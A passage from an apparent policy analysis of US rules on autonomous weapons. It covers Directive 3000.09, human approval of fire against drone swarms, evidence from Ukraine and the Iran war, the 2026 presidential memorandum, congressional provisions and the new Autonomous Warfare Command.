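Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the revision, described it as "not a major policy change" in Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role*. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, likewise judged that the revision clarified the policy more than it changed it. This is fair for the directive as a whole, because the update kept the definition of an autonomous weapon, the standard of human judgment and the two reviews.

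Horowitz's description understates the change for defence against drones. The Pentagon removed the need for senior approval to defend uncrewed vehicles and to defend with weapons placed elsewhere on a network, and Murray's argument could easily have covered both. Human Rights Watch, which supports arms control, objected in its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) that the new directive, like the old one, did nothing to curb the spread of autonomous weapons. That is true of the text, which regulates how the Pentagon builds and uses such weapons but prohibits none.

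There is no good evidence that Murray's remarks led to the update. Horowitz told reporters that the Pentagon must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and that "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" drove the release. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) gives the official reasons as advances in technology and changes in the department's structure and the security environment. Horowitz also told DefenseScoop that he wanted to clear up wording that might have caused confusion, but he didn't mention Murray. Allen cited Murray as an example of the confusion that an update should fix, but didn't suggest that Murray had prompted one.

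### Silence about the reviews

In March 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. According to Breaking Defense, this could mean either that no programme had met the conditions for review or that any that did had received a waiver.

After the update, officials stopped saying whether any weapon had entered review. At a briefing for campaign groups on January 30, 2023, one declined to comment "on individual weapons systems", according to Human Rights Watch. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* describes similar refusals over several months, including one by email that September. In August, however, a senior Pentagon expert told DefenseScoop's reporter that "we have started that process", and added that the details were classified. This suggests that at least one weapon had entered review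 by then, but it does not show which one or whether officials approved it.

Secrecy about a weapon's capabilities is easy to justify, but the Pentagon could publish the number of reviews and waivers without revealing much about any weapon. Those figures would still leave out most automatic defences against swarms unless the Pentagon also counted exemptions. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as still largely unforthcoming in June 2026, when President Trump ordered it to update the directive again.

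## Have the rules and practice moved as he predicted?

By 2026, the Army's civilian head was telling Congress that people cannot handle drone swarms alone, much as Murray had said five years earlier. There is far less evidence that American forces now let weapons fire without human approval, apart from the automatic defences they already had in 2021. The written rules may soon change. Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 in June 2026, but there was no public record of a new version by early December.

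### Automatic defence as a goal

Lt. Gen. Sean Gainey, who headed the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, came close to Murray's position at a symposium in Huntsville, Alabama, in August 2025. Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* paraphrases him as saying that future defences must be accurate and trustworthy enough to destroy drones and missiles "without having to involve a human". In the direct quotation, Gainey wanted a system that would identify the threat and then "auto-select the right interceptor or non-kinetic capability", which could mean a jammer.

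At Yuma, FIRESTORM chose the weapon, but operators still approved its choice. Gainey probably had automatic firing in mind as well as automatic selection, since he added that "we will push the boundaries on that, because we have to", and software that only recommends a weapon would not push them far. But he called this "where we would definitely like to go", so he evidently didn't think the military had reached that point. He also thought that bringing more sensors, intelligence and people to the job mattered more than autonomy.

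Defense One pointed out that the Navy's Phalanx gun already fires without human permission, and that land-based defences are becoming more automatic. The Marine Corps had begun training with the Marine Air Defense Integrated System (MADIS), a vehicle-mounted system that combines radar and cameras with a jammer, Stinger missiles and a 30-millimetre cannon. In March 2025 the defence company Anduril won a $200 million contract to make MADIS more autonomous and add a small drone that hunts other drones. More autonomy could equally mean faster tracking or automatic fire, so the contract is weak evidence that the Marines intend to stop approving shots.

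Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll made the same point about speed to the House Armed Services Committee on May 15, according to the Defense Department's *Army Leaders Testify to House on FY27 Budget Proposal* (2026). The Statesman's *‘A human being cannot do that alone’* quotes him as saying of reacting to drone swarms that "a human being cannot do that alone". He had also told reporters that a swarm is "nearly impossible" for human beings, according to Fox News' *Army secretary praises soldiers who reacted to Fort Stewart shooting, saved victims*.

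The word "alone" matters in his testimony because Driscoll was arguing for AI that helps people decide. Three days earlier, he had told the Senate Armed Services Committee about a project to make thousands of pieces of Army equipment share data, after which the Army could add AI models to help with decisions (*To Receive Testimony on the Posture of the Department of the Army*, 2026). He agreed with Murray about speed, but he is not on record in either hearing as proposing that a machine fire without approval.

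### The war with Iran

In the American and Israeli war against Iran, which began in February 2026, American forces faced the kind of attack these officials had in mind. Nextgov's *AI capabilities are needed to counter drone threats, senator says* (2026) describes frequent Iranian drone attacks, including deadly strikes on American forces. At the May 12 hearing, Sen. Roger Wicker, the committee's chairman, said that soldiers of the 1st Battalion, 43rd Air Defense Artillery were using Patriot systems against "persistent missile and drone threats".

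It is unclear who approved those shots. Wicker did not say whether the battalion used semi-automatic or automatic mode, or how many drones a battery faced at once. Without those details, the war does not show whether approving each shot was still practical.

The war provides more evidence about American attacks, where Murray wanted a human to stay in the decision. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Anthropic's AI model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, although many teams would have shared the work and could have prepared targets beforehand. Early in the war, the United States also mistakenly struck a girls' school it had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. If people approved that strike, as Pentagon policy statements imply, they didn't catch the mistake.

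Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, on September 16 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (quoted in Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could spot a bad recommendation and intervene before it did harm. If she is right, Murray's limit offers less protection than it seems to, because a person who takes part in every decision to kill may still lack the time or information to disagree with the machine.

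### Three to six people for one drone

Ukraine is the best place to look for automation under pressure, because drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Yet CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in July 2026, found that a typical strike there with one first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera, still takes three to six people. Each drone has its own pilot. Someone else watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to attack.

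This is evidence about attack, often against soldiers, so it doesn't contradict what Murray said about shooting down unmanned drones. It fits his expectation that people would go on making decisions to kill. But the crews are there largely because most drones depend on a radio link to an operator for steering, finding targets and firing, and become useless when jamming or terrain cuts it. An army that loses many drones this way has a strong reason to let them finish the attack themselves, even if its operators have plenty of time to decide. In Ukraine, jamming may do more to remove people from these decisions than the speed Murray worried about.

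CSIS contradicts itself on how far Russia has gone. It first states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself, and that Russia has come closest with its V2U drone. Later, while urging the United States to experiment sooner, it states that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". CSIS may be counting combat trials of the V2U as fielding. The first statement seems safer because CSIS describes there what full autonomy would require, including planning a route, finding a target and choosing how to strike it. Automatic target recognition and help with navigation, by contrast, are already routine in Ukraine.

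### Large salvos and coordinated swarms

Officials and reporters often call any large drone attack a swarm, whether or not the drones coordinate. CSIS reports that Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones, long-range attack drones of Iranian design, at Ukrainian cities in October 2025. That is about 170 a day, spread over many cities and hours. The total shows that Russia can send drones in great numbers, but not that the drones communicated or changed their plans together, as those Murray imagined would.

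Even an uncoordinated salvo can overwhelm an operator if so many drones reach one place together that there is too little time to decide on each. But long-range drones usually give more warning than Murray's swarm, which appeared three kilometres away. A Shahed flies at about 180 km/h. If radar picked up a hundred of them 40 kilometres out, one operator would have about 13 minutes, or eight seconds for each drone. That is still hurried, but it allows a brief check, which one second does not.

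Coordination between drones makes it harder to approve fire on them as a group. An operator can approve fire on twenty drones that hold the same course, and the approval stays valid as they approach. If the twenty split up, mix with friendly drones or send some ahead to jam the radar, the operator may have to decide again. The attacks in Ukraine and Iran therefore support Murray's warning about the number of drones more than his description of them "all talking to each other".

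### The order to rewrite the directive

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. According to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the two main aims of the update are to account for the rapid development of AI and to ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command". The update must also fit the memorandum's wider policy, which is to adopt AI faster, adapt commercial products, make sure systems are reliable and controllable, and hold commanders accountable for respecting civil liberties.

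The memorandum does not mention drone swarms or settle who should approve a shot. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon with a supervisor who can stop it would easily meet that definition. A weapon that nobody watches closely might also meet it, if engineers could correct it after a mistake. The memorandum criticizes rivals for using AI with little regard for "appropriate human oversight", which suggests that the White House wants to keep some, but "appropriate" is as vague here as it is in the directive.

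Arizona senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected in a June 12 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, fearing that a hasty rewrite of the directive would weaken testing and review and lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an adversary could trick a poorly tested weapon into harming civilians in an allied country, hoping the ally would then restrict American bases or flights. He asked Hegseth to answer six questions by June 26, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether the Pentagon had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory.

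The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 make the worry about friendly fire credible, and it applies to defensive weapons as much as offensive ones. Gallego's broader argument, which he made to NOTUS, is that taking people out of the decision makes it "easier to kill people", and therefore easier to go to war. That argument concerns attack, so it applies to defence against drones only if automatic fire later spreads to attack.

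A Pentagon official replied through NOTUS that policy ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official attributed this to Directive 3000.09, which contains no such requirement. The reply makes more sense if "in the loop" means that a person decided to use the weapon. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, quote a similar reading by Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who says the directive requires people to decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not to control it manually. On that reading, the assurance would hold even for a gun that fires on a hundred drones by itself.

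Michael Horowitz, who ran the 2023 revision, was less worried than Gallego about the rewrite. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, and that Congress could help by writing into law the human role in decisions to use force.

The September deadline passed, and there is no public record of a revised directive by early December. Oliverio was still citing the 2023 version on September 16. It is therefore unclear whether the Pentagon has widened the exemptions for swarm defence, changed the senior reviews or missed the deadline. According to Basumallik and colleagues, an earlier law requires the Pentagon to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, so Congress could learn of a revision before the public does. The memorandum also called for a classified annex within the same 90 days.

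CSIS wants the new version to apply the term "autonomous weapon system" to software as well as to drones and munitions. Just Security argued the same month for updating the definitions, but not overhauling them. Under the CSIS proposal, Murray's idea of a machine that decides which defences to use and in what order would itself count as an autonomous weapon if it could select targets and order weapons to fire without further human intervention. A program that only recommends weapons, like FIRESTORM, would not count as one.

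### What Congress would require

The Senate Armed Services Committee put its own rules for autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill on June 10. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the text would require that people be able to supervise the weapons, intervene or end an engagement, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The weapons would also have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and record how they selected targets.

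This is close to a legal requirement for human-on-the-loop control, so it would allow the automatic defence Murray described. A single switch that stops all firing could satisfy the "termination" requirement.

The records could be more useful than the switch in a fast attack. Investigators could use them to find out why a weapon chose the wrong target. The committee also wants a shared repository of failures and near misses, which could help prevent a repeat of the Patriot's problem, where operators had learned too little about the errors that tests revealed. But the committee would have the Pentagon's operational test office check these weapons, and the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

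The House committee's version, approved on June 5, leaves more to the Pentagon. Basumallik and colleagues report that it would require a new autonomous weapons policy within a year of becoming law, with procedures to identify who is responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force. A commander could then be answerable for turning on automatic fire even if no one had to approve individual shots.

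Liang thought the Senate provisions' prospects were uncertain. On December 3, lawmakers were still considering what else to put in the bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

The defence act for fiscal year 2026 already requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09 for a weapon. The text is in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The notice must describe the weapon, explain the waiver and estimate how long it will last. It must be unclassified, though the Pentagon may add a classified annex. The same duty will apply to any directive that replaces the present one.

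Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon can extend a waiver beyond its estimated duration without sending another notice. This law has a larger gap for swarm defence. Weapons exempt from senior review need no waiver to skip it, so the law wouldn't require the Pentagon to tell Congress about them.

### A new command and faster approvals

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30 (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). A four-star officer will lead the command, which will help the whole military buy and adopt drones and robots faster. The Senate committee had already proposed something similar, as Novelly reported in June (*Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*, 2026).

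The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and CSIS puts the request for fiscal year 2027 at roughly $54 billion.

Under a November 30 memo, the new command is to begin limited operations on October 1, 2027. The Pentagon plans to name a commander by January 7, 2027, and to discuss the command's powers with Congress before the end of 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, gives the command's mission as building and sustaining affordable unmanned forces. None of these published plans changes who approves a shot. The command could still influence that later, because the people who buy the weapons and write the training also help decide how much a single operator must supervise.

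The counter-drone orders of autumn 2026 deal with a different kind of approval. In his first memo, dated September 28 and released on October 2, Hegseth tells officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks. He aims to speed up safety reviews and permission to use radio frequencies, and to cut security approval for tested software from months to weeks or days, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*.

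A corrected version, issued on November 5, mostly changed which lawyers handle the reviews. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". These orders should put more defences in the field sooner and make officials more reluctant to refuse requests for them, but neither, as reported, newly authorises weapons to fire without a person's approval.

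### The understanding with China

After Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

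Bessent's version is broader than Murray's limit because it covers all military decisions, not only decisions to kill people. If "involved" means approving each shot, his version would rule out Phalanx in automatic mode, which the Navy has relied on for decades and is unlikely to give up. If it means that a person decides when to switch the weapon on, both countries could keep their automatic defences and build more. There is no written text, so neither government has committed to either meaning.
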